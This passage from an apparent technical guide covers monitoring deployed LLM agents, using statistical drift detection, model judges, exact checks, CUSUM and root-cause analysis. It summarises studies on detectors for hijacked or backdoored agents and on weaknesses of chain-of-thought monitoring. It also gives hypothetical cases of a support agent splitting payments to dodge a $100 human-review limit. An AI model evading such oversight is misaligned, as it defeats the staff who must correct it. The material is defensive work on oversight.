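*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) offers the broadest comparison of these signals, covering 2,823 agent runs. Dubey's monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the next step from the text, token probabilities and actions so far, and raises an alarm when its prediction errors build up. Dubey compared it with a model judge and with exact checks in ordinary code. Most of the failures were injected, and the paper is inconsistent about whether all of the runs or only 770 used real tools.

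The monitor was best at detecting changes in behaviour. It detected 48% to 100% of loops, depending on the dataset, and 66% to 86% of abrupt changes of goal in four of five datasets. It detected at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document. No monitor that relied on surprise at individual steps detected slow changes of goal.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of runs with corrupted tool results, all of which the monitor caught. A newer judge might do better, but this is still good evidence for using both a judge and the monitor, because their mistakes were so different.

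The exact checks recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the tool results it had received, and confirmed that it had made every required call. On the same runs as the monitor, they did better:

| Method | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

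Dubey had written the checks after studying failures in this dataset, so he tested them unchanged on 120 new runs. The two checks together caught 93% of failures and flagged none of 64 healthy runs. These tasks suited the method because each answer contained a total that code could recalculate.

Code can also check that the support agent's refund does not exceed the price paid and that the amount promised in the reply matches the payment. It can't determine whether the mug was really broken, or detect that the order lookup returned $24 for an $18 mug, because every later step would use the wrong price. *DriftGuard* scores changes in actions separately from changes in outcomes, since a changed plan may still be harmless. The shop therefore still needs a judge or a member of staff to review a sample of results.

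### Refusals, complaints and corrections

The support agent should hand off claims above $100 to a person. If it hands off fewer after a model update, it may be refusing them itself or looking for a way around the limit. The shop should measure handoffs as a share of claims above $100, since the number of handoffs also depends on how many large claims arrive. It should take the count from the control code, not from the agent's replies.

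Tool errors may give little warning that an agent is exceeding its authority. Cao and colleagues had model judges review the first violation in each run, and the judges classed 85.4% of these violations as steps that advanced the task, with no sign that the agent had merely made an error. This evidence is tentative because the judges' agreement was barely above chance on one standard measure, though that measure is unreliable when nearly all labels are the same.

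Complaints can expose problems that no existing check covers, as they did with Claude's server faults in 2025. But a customer who receives too much money is unlikely to complain, and one who believes a false promise of a refund may wait a week before complaining. Corrections during a conversation, such as "no, the other order", arrive sooner. The case for monitoring complaints and corrections rests on incidents like the Claude faults and on argument, not on controlled comparisons.

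### Token probabilities and embeddings

Token probabilities work well for checking a rented model because the test sends the same short prompt every time. In live use every prompt is different, so the probabilities also vary with the customer's topic and language. When Dubey removed them from his monitor in four datasets, its AUROC stayed the same to three decimal places. AUROC is another name for the AUC used above to compare model-identity checks, and here it is the chance that a monitor scores a failing run above a healthy one.

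Other studies have found useful information in token probabilities. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) examined about 50 tasks and found that a score based on these probabilities rose consistently after a tool returned an error. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) examined 500 programming runs and found that the model's uncertainty in its reasoning and its uncertainty in its actions were related to failure in opposite directions. A measure that combined the two would hide the relation. That might explain Dubey's result, since his monitor summarised the probabilities for each whole step, but he did not test this explanation.

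When a provider withholds the probabilities, *Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses those of a second model that reads the agent's work. The second model's one-word verdict was the best measure of general correctness, while the probability the second model gave to the agent's exact text was best for detecting wrong arguments. To choose between them, a team would need to know which error it was looking for, and it could usually write a direct check for that error instead.

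Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, also change when customers raise new subjects. They are more useful for comparing two texts within a run. Dubey added nine measures of content, including how well each tool result matched the query, and raised detection of corrupted content from about 28% to 59%.

### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out reasoning before they act. If the support agent makes two $70 payments to one customer, the payment records alone can't show whether it was avoiding the $100 limit or thought two items were broken, but its reasoning might.

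An agent's reasoning can also change while its results stay the same. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications, but for different reasons that someone could exploit. It proposes tracking shifts in the agent's written reasoning and sending large, lasting ones for review. The paper doesn't test this proposal experimentally, and it notes that written reasoning is only a proxy for hidden reasoning.

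Developers' reports in 2026 suggest that warnings from monitors that read an agent's reasoning are becoming a worse proxy for its behaviour. Given OpenAI's findings on o3 and GPT-6 Astra, a team can't assume that fewer warnings mean better behaviour.

Sometimes there may be little or no reasoning text to read. Bühler and colleagues note that some providers return the reasoning in encrypted form. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites research on models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. It also cites a September 2026 Fortune article about safety experts who are alarmed by reports that Astra uses a new architecture, which they fear makes models harder to control.

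A monitor can detect hijacked agents well without seeing their reasoning. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that asks a language model whether each tool call serves the user's request. Given only the request and the calls, it separated hijacked runs from healthy ones with an AUROC of 0.930. The study didn't test whether adding the agent's reasoning would have helped.

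Staff should investigate when the agent's written reasoning reveals a problem, such as splitting a payment to avoid the limit, but they should not treat innocent-looking reasoning as evidence that its actions were acceptable.

### Moving a monitor to another model or toolset

A monitor that learns normal behaviour from one model may flag another model's normal behaviour as a fault. Dubey calibrated his monitor on healthy runs of Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks, tools and injected failures. On Llama, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.527 and flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised its AUROC to 0.885. The exact checks caught all 110 failures on Llama and flagged none of the 10 healthy runs, without any adjustment.

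Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, found a similar problem using 1,198 traces from six models, with misbehaviour planted in half of the traces. Detectors trained on one model's traces were 92.7% accurate on that model but 49.2% accurate on the others, which is no better than guessing. A detector trained on traces from all six models reached 89.8%, or 90.6% when it was also told which model produced each trace, so nearly all the improvement came from training on every model.

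Half of Sanna's ten timing measures varied widely between models, but none of the 15 sequence measures did. The models ran on different providers' servers, which may explain some of the timing variation. The traces were synthetic, and each test used only 40. The shop should still be cautious about alarms based on timing, because an ordinary server change could set them off.

New tools can make a monitor less reliable even if the model stays the same. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on sequences of tool calls in AgentDrift, a set of synthetic traces in which some agents follow instructions planted in tool results. They then hid the tools' names to imitate unfamiliar tools. With every name hidden, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and the share of healthy traces it flagged rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A simpler detector that ignored tool names kept an AUROC of 0.830. Hiding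 some names at random during training kept false flags below about 7%, although the AUROC still fell to 0.794.

Detectors trained on AgentDrift performed close to chance on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, with every AUROC between 0.473 and 0.520. Some of these detectors had probably learned artefacts of how the data were made. In AgentDojo, for example, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no healthy ones, so a detector could score almost perfectly by finding those phrases, without learning anything about hijacked behaviour.

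AlignmentCheck was trained on neither set and worked on both, perhaps because it judges each action against the user's request. But Meta had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo, so the 0.930 may be too high. The shop can't assume a published score will apply to its own agent, so it needs labelled runs from that agent to check.

### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false flags when harmful actions are rare. Suppose the support agent makes 1,000,000 tool calls, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor flags all 10. If its false-positive rate is 1.73%, like that of the monitor Pallakonda and colleagues recommended, it also flags about 17,300 legitimate calls. Only about 1 in 1,700 flagged calls is harmful, and reviewing all the flags at one minute each would take about 288 hours.

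The share of flags that are real is called precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of calls that are harmful, TPR is the share of harmful calls the monitor flags, and FPR is the share of legitimate calls it flags. For half the flagged calls to be harmful in this example, FPR would have to be about 0.001%.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common harmful cases are, so a detector can have a high AUROC but low precision when those cases are rare. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. If 20 of 1,000 sessions were hijacked, it would catch about 15 and wrongly flag 188 of the other 980, for a precision of 7.6%. Precision also depends on what the healthy traffic looks like, because the detector flagged 38.7% of healthy sessions designed to look suspicious but 11.8% of ordinary ones.

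AlignmentCheck had the same difficulty. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision on AgentDojo was 9.6% with Llama 3.3 70B and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, its precision with Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 5.4%. The researchers also audited eleven earlier evaluations, where attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that also included normal cases. Such high rates would make any detector's flags look far more reliable than they are in ordinary use.

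The share of calls flagged can also understate the disruption if one flag stops a whole run. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector for agents about to leak information. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of calls, the detector flagged at least one call in 59% of runs. With a stricter threshold, set for whole runs, it caught only 26% of leaking runs by their first leak.

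A second check can reduce the workload. If it kept 9 of the 10 harmful calls and only 1% of the false flags, staff would have 182 flags to review, about 1 in 20 of them real. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because both checks tend to wrongly flag unusual but legitimate calls.

The shop can also monitor the number of flags without reading each one. If a normal million calls produces 17,300 flags and the next million produces 20,000, either the agent or its traffic has probably changed. But chance alone typically moves the count by about 130, so nobody would notice ten harmful calls in the total. The shop can use totals to detect broad shifts, but it needs exact checks for rare, serious actions.

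### A minimal set of signals

A team that can maintain only a few signals could reasonably prioritise them in the order below. This order is a judgement, because nobody has tested all the signals on one agent.

| Rank | Signal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payments, sent emails and database access, matched with the trace | Experiments for system calls (Bühler and colleagues); argument for business records |
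| 2 | Exact checks on amounts, recipients, required calls and order | Experiments for totals and required calls (Dubey); argument for recipients and order |
| 3 | Action rates and transitions for each type of request, compared with the agent's own baseline | Experiments on the need for a local baseline (Dubey, Sanna); argument for simple transition tables |
| 4 | A judge's verdict on a sample of runs | Experiments (Dubey) |
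| 5 | Steps, retries and cost | Experiments, though task difficulty complicates them (Naagarajan and Streif) |
| 6 | Handoffs, refusals, corrections and complaints | Argument and past incidents |

Outside records come first because the other checks are only as reliable as the data they use. Written reasoning is most useful after one of these signals has raised an alarm, when staff are investigating a particular run. The shop can leave out token probabilities and general embedding scores until it has tested them on its own traces and found that they catch failures the six signals miss.

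## Setting alarms on live behaviour

After choosing its signals, the shop has to decide how large a change should alert staff. A live monitor runs for as long as the agent does, so random variation will eventually trigger a false alarm. The average run length is the mean number of agent runs before a false alarm if nothing changes. Detection delay is the number of runs, or the time, between a real change and the alarm it causes. Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. In the examples below, the support agent handles 1,000 runs a day.

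### Choosing a baseline, a window and slices

The baseline should come from a period with no known changes to the model, instructions or tools. It should cover whole weeks, because customers may write about different things on Mondays and Saturdays. Someone should also read a sample of the traces from that period, since any fault already present will count as normal behaviour.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, encountered this problem when older models such as GPT-4o mini tracked budgets or stock over 100-turn conversations. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. The decline began at the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline. For most versions of the accuracy monitor, no threshold kept false alarms within the 5% target.

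A short baseline also gives a poor estimate. If an action occurred in 20 of 1,000 baseline runs, its true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%. A month of data would narrow that range to about 1.8% to 2.2%.

The window is the stretch of recent runs that the shop compares with the baseline. The earlier sample-size formula for a known rate also gives the smallest change that a window can reliably detect. For an action with a well-measured baseline rate of 2%, a 5% false-alarm rate per check and 80% power, the results are:

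| Window | Time to fill | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|
| 200 runs | 5 hours | 2% to 4.9% |
| 1,000 runs | 1 day | 2% to 3.2% |
| 5,000 runs | 5 days | 2% to 2.5% |

A longer window can catch smaller changes, but it catches them later. More frequent checks make small changes harder to detect, because the shop has to divide the same false-alarm allowance among them. Şenol calculated that for one conversation with 80% accuracy, the smallest drop a 20-turn window could reveal was 24 points with a single check and 38 points with 67 checks. Pooling 18 conversations reduced these figures to 5 and 9 points, so the shop should combine similar conversations instead of setting an alarm on each one.

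Slices should reflect where a fault is likely to concentrate, such as in one language, request type, agent version or product setting. But if German refund requests make up 5% of traffic, a window of 1,000 of these runs takes 20 days to fill. The shop should therefore choose a few slices where a fault would matter and watch the rest in larger groups.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

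To compare all the agent's actions at once, the shop can use total variation, the measure already used for matched pairs. It is half the sum of the differences between each action's share in the baseline and its share in the current window. Suppose damage claims end in these four ways:

| Action | Baseline | This week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Ask for a photograph | 18% | 20% | 2 points |
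| Hand off to a person | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Refuse | 2% | 8% | 6 points |

The differences add up to 16 points, and total variation is half that, or 8%, so at least 8% of runs would have to end differently to turn one distribution into the other.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino also use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a p_a\log_2\frac{p_a}{m_a} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a q_a\log_2\frac{q_a}{m_a}$$

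Here $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the shares of action $a$ in the baseline and in the current window. Both measures run from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no action in common, but neither shows whether a change is harmful. In the example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.016, and refusals account for 87% of it because they quadrupled. They account for only 6 of the 16 percentage points of change used to compute total variation. Jensen-Shannon divergence is therefore the better choice if the shop cares about rare actions becoming more common, while total variation is easier to explain to staff.

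A distance needs a threshold because two samples from an unchanged agent also differ. With 200 runs in each sample, total variation would exceed 9% at least one time in 20 by chance, so a distance of 8% could easily be chance. With 2,000 runs in each, the limit is about 3%, so 8% would be strong evidence of a change.

The shop can find its own limit by taking many pairs of windows from a period without a shift, calculating the distance for each pair, and choosing the distance that only 1% of pairs exceed. Each window should be a real stretch of consecutive runs, because shuffling the runs first would remove the normal differences between mornings and evenings and make the limit too low.

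Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, monitored language models that choose from a fixed list of options. They set their alarms using simulated streams without a shift, allowing at most 5% of the streams to raise a false alarm. One test compared the mix of options chosen in windows of 50 choices with the usual mix. It caught 95–99% of changes in how often each option was correct, while monitors of the model's confidence and of embeddings missed them. The changes were large, with imbalances of 10 or 100 to 1, but the result supports starting with simple counts.

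A few periods without a false alarm can't confirm that a threshold works. Şenol notes that after 12 streams with no false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be 22%. Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 such streams, which is more than a year if each stream lasts a week.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

An agent can do something slightly too often for weeks without any single window crossing its limit. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this problem by adding up the evidence run by run. E. S. Page published the method in 1954. It scores each run in the same way as Wald's test for comparing two versions, but the total never falls below zero:

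$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right)$$

Here $p_0(x_t)$ is the probability of what happened in run $t$ at the baseline rate, and $p_1(x_t)$ is its probability at the higher rate the shop wants to detect. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the score is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. Keeping the total from falling below zero prevents months of good behaviour from building up a large negative total that would delay detection of a new fault.

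The shop raises an alarm when the total reaches $\ln(10{,}000)$, or 9.21. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves that a threshold of this form keeps the average run length at 10,000 or more. For the shop, that means an average of at least ten days before a false alarm.

| | Familiar action | Nearly unseen action |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 2% | 0.01% |
| Rate to detect | 4% | 1% |
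| Score when the action occurs | +0.693 | +4.605 |
| Score when it doesn't | −0.0206 | −0.00995 |
| Average gain per run after the change | 0.00793 | 0.0362 |
| Approximate delay | 1,160 runs | 250 runs |

The delay is the threshold divided by the average gain. For the familiar action, the gain is 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206, or 0.00793, and 9.21 / 0.00793 is about 1,160. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the general rule:

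$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{average run length})}{D}, \qquad D = p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures the average evidence gained from each run after the change.

The alarm for the nearly unseen action comes more than four times sooner than the alarm for the familiar one, even though its rate rises by only one percentage point instead of two. When an action normally occurs once in 10,000 runs, almost every occurrence is strong evidence of a change. One more occurrence of an action that normally appears in 2% of runs is only weak evidence. Over 1,160 runs, the shop would expect 23 occurrences of the familiar action and see about 46, and it needs most of that excess to rule out chance.

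These delays are first-order estimates, which ignore how far the total exceeds the threshold after the last score. For the nearly unseen action, two occurrences bring the total close to 9.21, but the small losses between them usually keep it just below. The alarm then triggers only after a third occurrence, so the real delay is closer to 300 runs.

No other method can do much better than CUSUM when false alarms must be very rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts how Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the theoretical minimum as the required average run length grows. There is also some evidence from language models. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a CUSUM with learned scores detected the start of the false passages it caught within 11 to 13 tokens. A simpler detector that judged each token separately took 31 tokens at the same false-alarm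 rate.

The threshold of $\ln(10{,}000)$ is very cautious. If the runs are independent and the 2% baseline is right, the average run length for the familiar action is about two million. A threshold of 4 would give an average run length of about 10,000 and cut the first-order delay to about 500 runs. The shop could choose such a threshold by simulation, but it would lose the margin that protects it if those assumptions fail.

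The shop also has to choose which rate to look for. The running total in the alarm for a rise from 2% to 4% grows on average only if the true rate is above 2.9%. If the rate settles at 2.5%, the total tends to fall, and the alarm goes off only after an unlikely cluster of occurrences. *Many Steps into One* (2026) discusses this situation, known as negative drift. A CUSUM tuned to a rise from 0.01% to 1% has the same weakness. An action that became 20 times as common, at 0.2%, could go unnoticed for a very long time.

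The remedy is to run several CUSUMs tuned to different rates. More alarms bring more false alarms, but raising each threshold corrects for this. With 20 alarms, raising each threshold from $\ln(10{,}000)$ to $\ln(200{,}000)$ keeps the average run length for the whole set at 10,000 or more. The detection delay grows by only about a third, because it is roughly proportional to the threshold. The same correction works for alarms on different slices.

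### Dependent runs and seasonal use

The guarantee of Shin and colleagues holds even if runs are dependent, provided that, whatever has happened so far, the chance of the action in the next run is no higher than the baseline rate. Agents can easily break this condition. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* for treating an agent's interactions as a dependent process, since users adapt to earlier replies and tools create feedback loops.

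Suppose one customer sends the same odd request three times and the agent takes the nearly unseen action each time. CUSUM treats these as three separate pieces of evidence and raises an alarm, although only one unusual thing has happened. A courier outage can have the same effect if 50 customers contact the agent about it. The shop can count each customer at most once a day and treat all runs affected by a known outage as one event. It then has fewer observations, so real changes take longer to detect.

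Seasonal use can cause false alarms even when runs are independent. If customers normally return 2% of orders in November and 4% in January, an alarm tuned to detect a change of that size will go off on about the second day of January. A better baseline gives each run its own expected rate, based on the type of request and the time of year. CUSUM allows this because $p_0$ and $p_1$ can differ from run to run. A shop in its first year has no data from a previous January, but it can still monitor the agent's actions within each type of request, which should change less than the overall mix.

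### Monitoring by betting

The CUSUM guarantee is easier to understand through the betting game behind e-values. The gambler again starts with $1, this time betting that an action has become more common than its baseline rate, $\theta$. After each run, the gambler's wealth becomes

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\left[1+\lambda_t(X_t-\theta)\right]$$

$X_t$ is 1 if the action occurred and 0 if it didn't, and $\lambda_t$ sets the size of the bet. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) uses this formula for any measurement between 0 and 1, so $X_t$ could also be a judge's score. With $\theta$ at 2% and $\lambda_t$ at 1.02, wealth doubles when the action occurs and falls by about 2% when it doesn't. The CUSUM scores for the familiar action are the logarithms of these multipliers, which is why the score was 0.693, the logarithm of 2, when the action occurred.

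At the baseline rate, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. A new gambler joins with $1 at every run, because the change could begin at any time. After $t$ runs without a change, all the gamblers together have $t$ dollars on average. For one of them to have $10,000, the group must have at least that much, which takes at least 10,000 runs on average. This holds even if staff check the totals continuously.

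The bet can also change from run to run, as long as the monitor places it before the result is known, so the monitor can learn what to look for. A fixed monitor trades sensitivity against breadth. An alarm on refunds paid before an order lookup detects that fault quickly but misses all others. An alarm on how far each trace lies from the average could respond to many kinds of change, but ordinary variation in the unchanged parts of the trace would slow it down.

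Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, reduce this trade-off with a monitor that learns as it goes:

1. Before the next case arrives, use the earlier ones to guess when a change happened, and train a classifier to separate cases before and after that point.
2. Give the new case a score with this classifier.
3. Subtract the average score of a calibration set, a group of cases from a known healthy period. If nothing has changed, the difference should average about zero, so the bet makes no money.
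4. Update the wealth and raise an alarm if it reaches the threshold.

The proof guarantees the average run length only as the calibration set becomes very large, but 30 cases controlled false alarms well in the experiments. The classifier must not learn from the calibration cases, because that would make the comparison unfair.

The method was tested on three kinds of data. In restaurant reviews, the share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. In bird photographs, some features became more common, including yellow bills, which rose from 17% to 64%. The third set was AI-drafted clinical notes, with doctors' edits, from a San Francisco hospital system in the 60 days before and after a model update.

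The learning monitors detected the hospital's update substantially faster than the fixed ones and were faster overall on the other data. A version in which a language model proposed yes/no questions was fastest on the reviews, where it learned to check whether a review mentioned ambiance. Versions that used embeddings were faster on the clinical notes because the update had changed the whole structure of the drafts. Combining both approaches was fastest or nearly fastest on every dataset.

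One fixed monitor was slow even with a description of the true change in the reviews, so even a correct guess can be hard to turn into a good measure. But the artificial shifts were large, and none of the data were tool calls. A learning monitor also needs several examples before it can find a pattern. The shop should keep direct alarms for rare, serious actions and use learning monitors to look for changes it hasn't thought of.

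### Correcting a model judge with a few human labels

For signals that need a judge, such as whether a reply misled the customer, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a model's verdicts on many runs with people's verdicts on a few:

$$\hat{R} = J_{\text{unchecked}} + \left(H_{\text{checked}} - J_{\text{checked}}\right)$$

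$J$ is the error rate according to the judge and $H$ is the rate according to people. Suppose the judge finds errors in 6% of 1,500 replies that people haven't checked. People review another 100 replies and find 9 errors where the judge found 5. The judge's rate on those 100 replies is four percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 10%.

The monitor raises an alarm when the lowest plausible value of the average error rate since deployment exceeds the highest plausible baseline rate by more than a chosen tolerance. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise and delays the alarm, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds because the human labels correct the judge's bias.

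In the language-model test, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. From step 200, the monitored model got questions it couldn't answer, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. With true labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. Adding the judge's labels brought it forward to about step 500, which cut the delay from 250 steps to 220. The judge's quality mattered more than this 30-step improvement suggests. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and the weight of its labels adjusted automatically, the average alarm came at step 450.

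These savings are useful, but the delays are still long, even though the tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default. The method also gets slower the longer the agent has been deployed, because it averages over the whole period since deployment. Suppose the support agent misleads 5% of customers for 50 weeks and then 10%, and the shop tolerates a rise of two percentage points. The average would take another 33 weeks to pass 7%. The shop should restart the average regularly, such as every month, and allow for the extra chances of a false alarm.

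### The goblins, a shift nobody had specified

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless shift that no alarm was set to detect. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for them to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, but the company didn't find this especially alarming.

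After a larger rise with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked again and found the mentions concentrated in one optional setting, a "Nerdy" personality. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The rate in that setting relative to the rate elsewhere was therefore

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

A monitor that counted the word separately for each personality could have revealed this concentration much earlier. Slicing helps because an overall rate dilutes a local change. If a word's rate rises tenfold in 2.5% of responses and stays the same elsewhere, the overall rate rises by only 22.5%. With a starting rate of 0.1%, CUSUM would need about 26,000 responses in total to detect the change in the slice, and about 390,000 to detect it in the overall rate. (These rates are invented, since OpenAI published only relative figures.)

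At ChatGPT's scale, even the larger number is small. Setting up the monitor mainly required knowing that the word was worth counting and that it was useful to split the counts by personality. OpenAI could also have counted every word in every setting. With 50,000 words and 20 settings, there would be a million alarms, and the threshold would have to rise from $\ln(10{,}000)$ to $\ln(10{,}000{,}000{,}000)$, which makes each delay only 2.5 times as long. The harder problem would be the number of true alarms, because words also become more common when a film comes out or a season changes. Someone would still have to decide which changes mattered, and in November OpenAI had the goblin figure but did not act on it.

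OpenAI had instructed the Nerdy personality to be playful, so a difference between settings wasn't a fault in itself. A rise within that setting from one model to the next would have been a better reason to investigate. But monitoring only that slice would not have been enough, because the habit grew by nearly the same proportion during training without the Nerdy instructions, and GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4. The shop should keep an alarm on the overall rate as well as on its slices.

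### Slow drift and rolling baselines

A team may use a rolling baseline, such as the previous four weeks, to avoid alarms from old, accepted changes. This can hide slow drift, as can replacing the regression suite's baseline after every release. Suppose the support agent's refusal rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 points a week. Each week's rate is only 0.25 points above the average of the previous four, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.19 points. An alarm set at three times that chance variation will probably not go off for months, while refusals reach 7.2% after a year. The rise would pass the same limit after about six weeks if the team used a fixed baseline from the first month.

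*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows that this is a general weakness. If readings are independent and the baseline consists of the last 200, a lasting shift can cause extra alarms only during the 200 readings after it begins, because after that the baseline contains only the new behaviour. CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline rolls forward.

In a simulation by Helm and colleagues, five agents learned from one another as facts changed. A monitor with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms about this normal learning. A rolling baseline mostly avoided those alarms but missed a harmful change spread over 800 steps. They conjecture that no monitor can accept all legitimate change and also detect every harmful change made slowly enough.

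The shop should therefore run both comparisons. The rolling baseline is better for detecting sudden changes, and the fixed one for detecting small changes that add up. When the fixed comparison raises an alarm because of a deliberate change, such as a new refund limit, an employee can approve a new fixed baseline and record the reason. The shop should keep the old baseline too, as it does for the regression suite.

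## Finding the cause of an alarm and responding

An alarm shows that the agent's measured behaviour has changed, but the shop can't choose a lasting remedy until it knows why. For example, rolling back the agent could stop overpayments caused by a new instruction, but if a courier is dropping parcels, the shop would have to complain to the courier instead.

### Separating traffic from behaviour

Suppose the shop has given its support agent a web search tool for questions about products. The agent searches in 5% of simple requests and 30% of hard ones. With 80% simple requests, the overall search rate is 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 30%, or 10%. One day the rate reaches 14% and an alarm goes off. Two quite different changes would produce that figure:

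| | Share of hard requests | Search rate, simple | Search rate, hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 20% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| More hard requests | 36% | 5% | 30% | 14% |
| New behaviour on hard requests | 20% | 5% | 50% | 14% |

The overall search rate can't distinguish a traffic shift from a change in the agent or its tools, but the rates by type of request can. If hard requests have become more common and the agent still searches in 30% of them, the cause is a traffic shift. If the mix of requests is the same and the agent now searches in half of the hard ones, the agent or its tools have changed. A day of 1,000 runs contains about 200 hard requests, and chance typically moves their search rate by about 3 percentage points, so a rise of 20 points is very unlikely to be chance.

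Often both change at once. The formula for the overall action rate then gives a way to divide the rise:

$$\Delta P(a) = \sum_c \left[P_1(c)-P_0(c)\right]P_0(a \mid c) + \sum_c P_1(c)\left[P_1(a \mid c)-P_0(a \mid c)\right]$$

The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. The first sum is the effect of the new mix at the old search rates, and the second is the effect of the new search rates. If hard requests rise to 25% of traffic and the agent searches in 41% of them, the overall rate is again 14%. The mix accounts for 1.25 points of the rise and the agent's behaviour for 2.75. Applying the new search rates first would give 1.8 points for the mix and 2.2 for behaviour, because part of the rise comes from the agent handling the extra hard requests at the new search rate, which involves both changes. The shop should use the same order every time.

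The shop also has to label each request before the agent acts, using the customer's first message and the order record. If it labelled a request hard whenever the run took more than ten steps, then when the agent started searching more, more simple requests would be labelled hard, and a policy shift would look like a traffic shift.

A label can also be too broad. A product recall might fill the hard group with questions that always need a search, raising the group's search rate even though the agent hasn't changed. To check, the shop can send last month's hard requests to today's agent in the test environment. If the agent searches in about 30% of them, the change is probably in the live requests or tools, not the agent.

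### The order of checks

It makes sense to begin with checks that are cheap and that the later ones depend on:

1. Logging. Compare the logged searches with the search company's bill. If the bill hasn't risen, the control code may have started to log help-page searches as web searches.
2. Traffic. Compare the mix of requests and the search rate for each type.
3. Tools and data. Compare what the tools returned before and after the alarm. If the help-page search has begun to return nothing, the agent may be turning to the web instead.
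4. Instructions. Read every edit since the baseline, including edits to tool descriptions, help pages and the agent's stored notes.
5. Model. Run the model-identity check and ask the provider about recent changes.

This order is a judgement, and the dated record of changes can be a reason to depart from it. If someone edited the instructions an hour before the alarm, the shop should look there first. It should also keep looking until the causes it has found account for the whole shift in behaviour. Faults overlapped in Anthropic's servers in 2025 and again in Claude Code in 2026, which made the causes harder to find both times.

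### Swapping one component at a time

If the logs and traffic don't explain the change, the shop can rerun its regression suite on the current agent in the frozen test environment. If the results match the baseline, the change probably comes from the live tools or data, or appears only under conditions the suite doesn't test. If the results differ, something in the agent has changed, and the shop can find it by swapping components.

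Suppose the model and the instructions changed in the same week. The shop runs the suite's 200 hard requests with each combination and gets these search rates:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 30% | 32% |
| **New model** | 33% | 50% |

Differences of two or three points could easily be chance, so neither change has a clear effect alone. The rise comes from the two together. A developer who added one change at a time to the old version would wrongly rule out both. Undoing one change at a time from the new version would show that undoing either removes the rise. The shop should therefore swap components in both directions. With four changed components, this takes ten configurations, compared with 16 for every combination.

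The shop can't run the old model if the provider has withdrawn it. It can still vary the other components and compare the new traces with the stored baseline, but it can't separate the model's effect from its interaction with the instructions. This is a good reason to test a replacement while both models are available.

### Deciding whether the change is a problem

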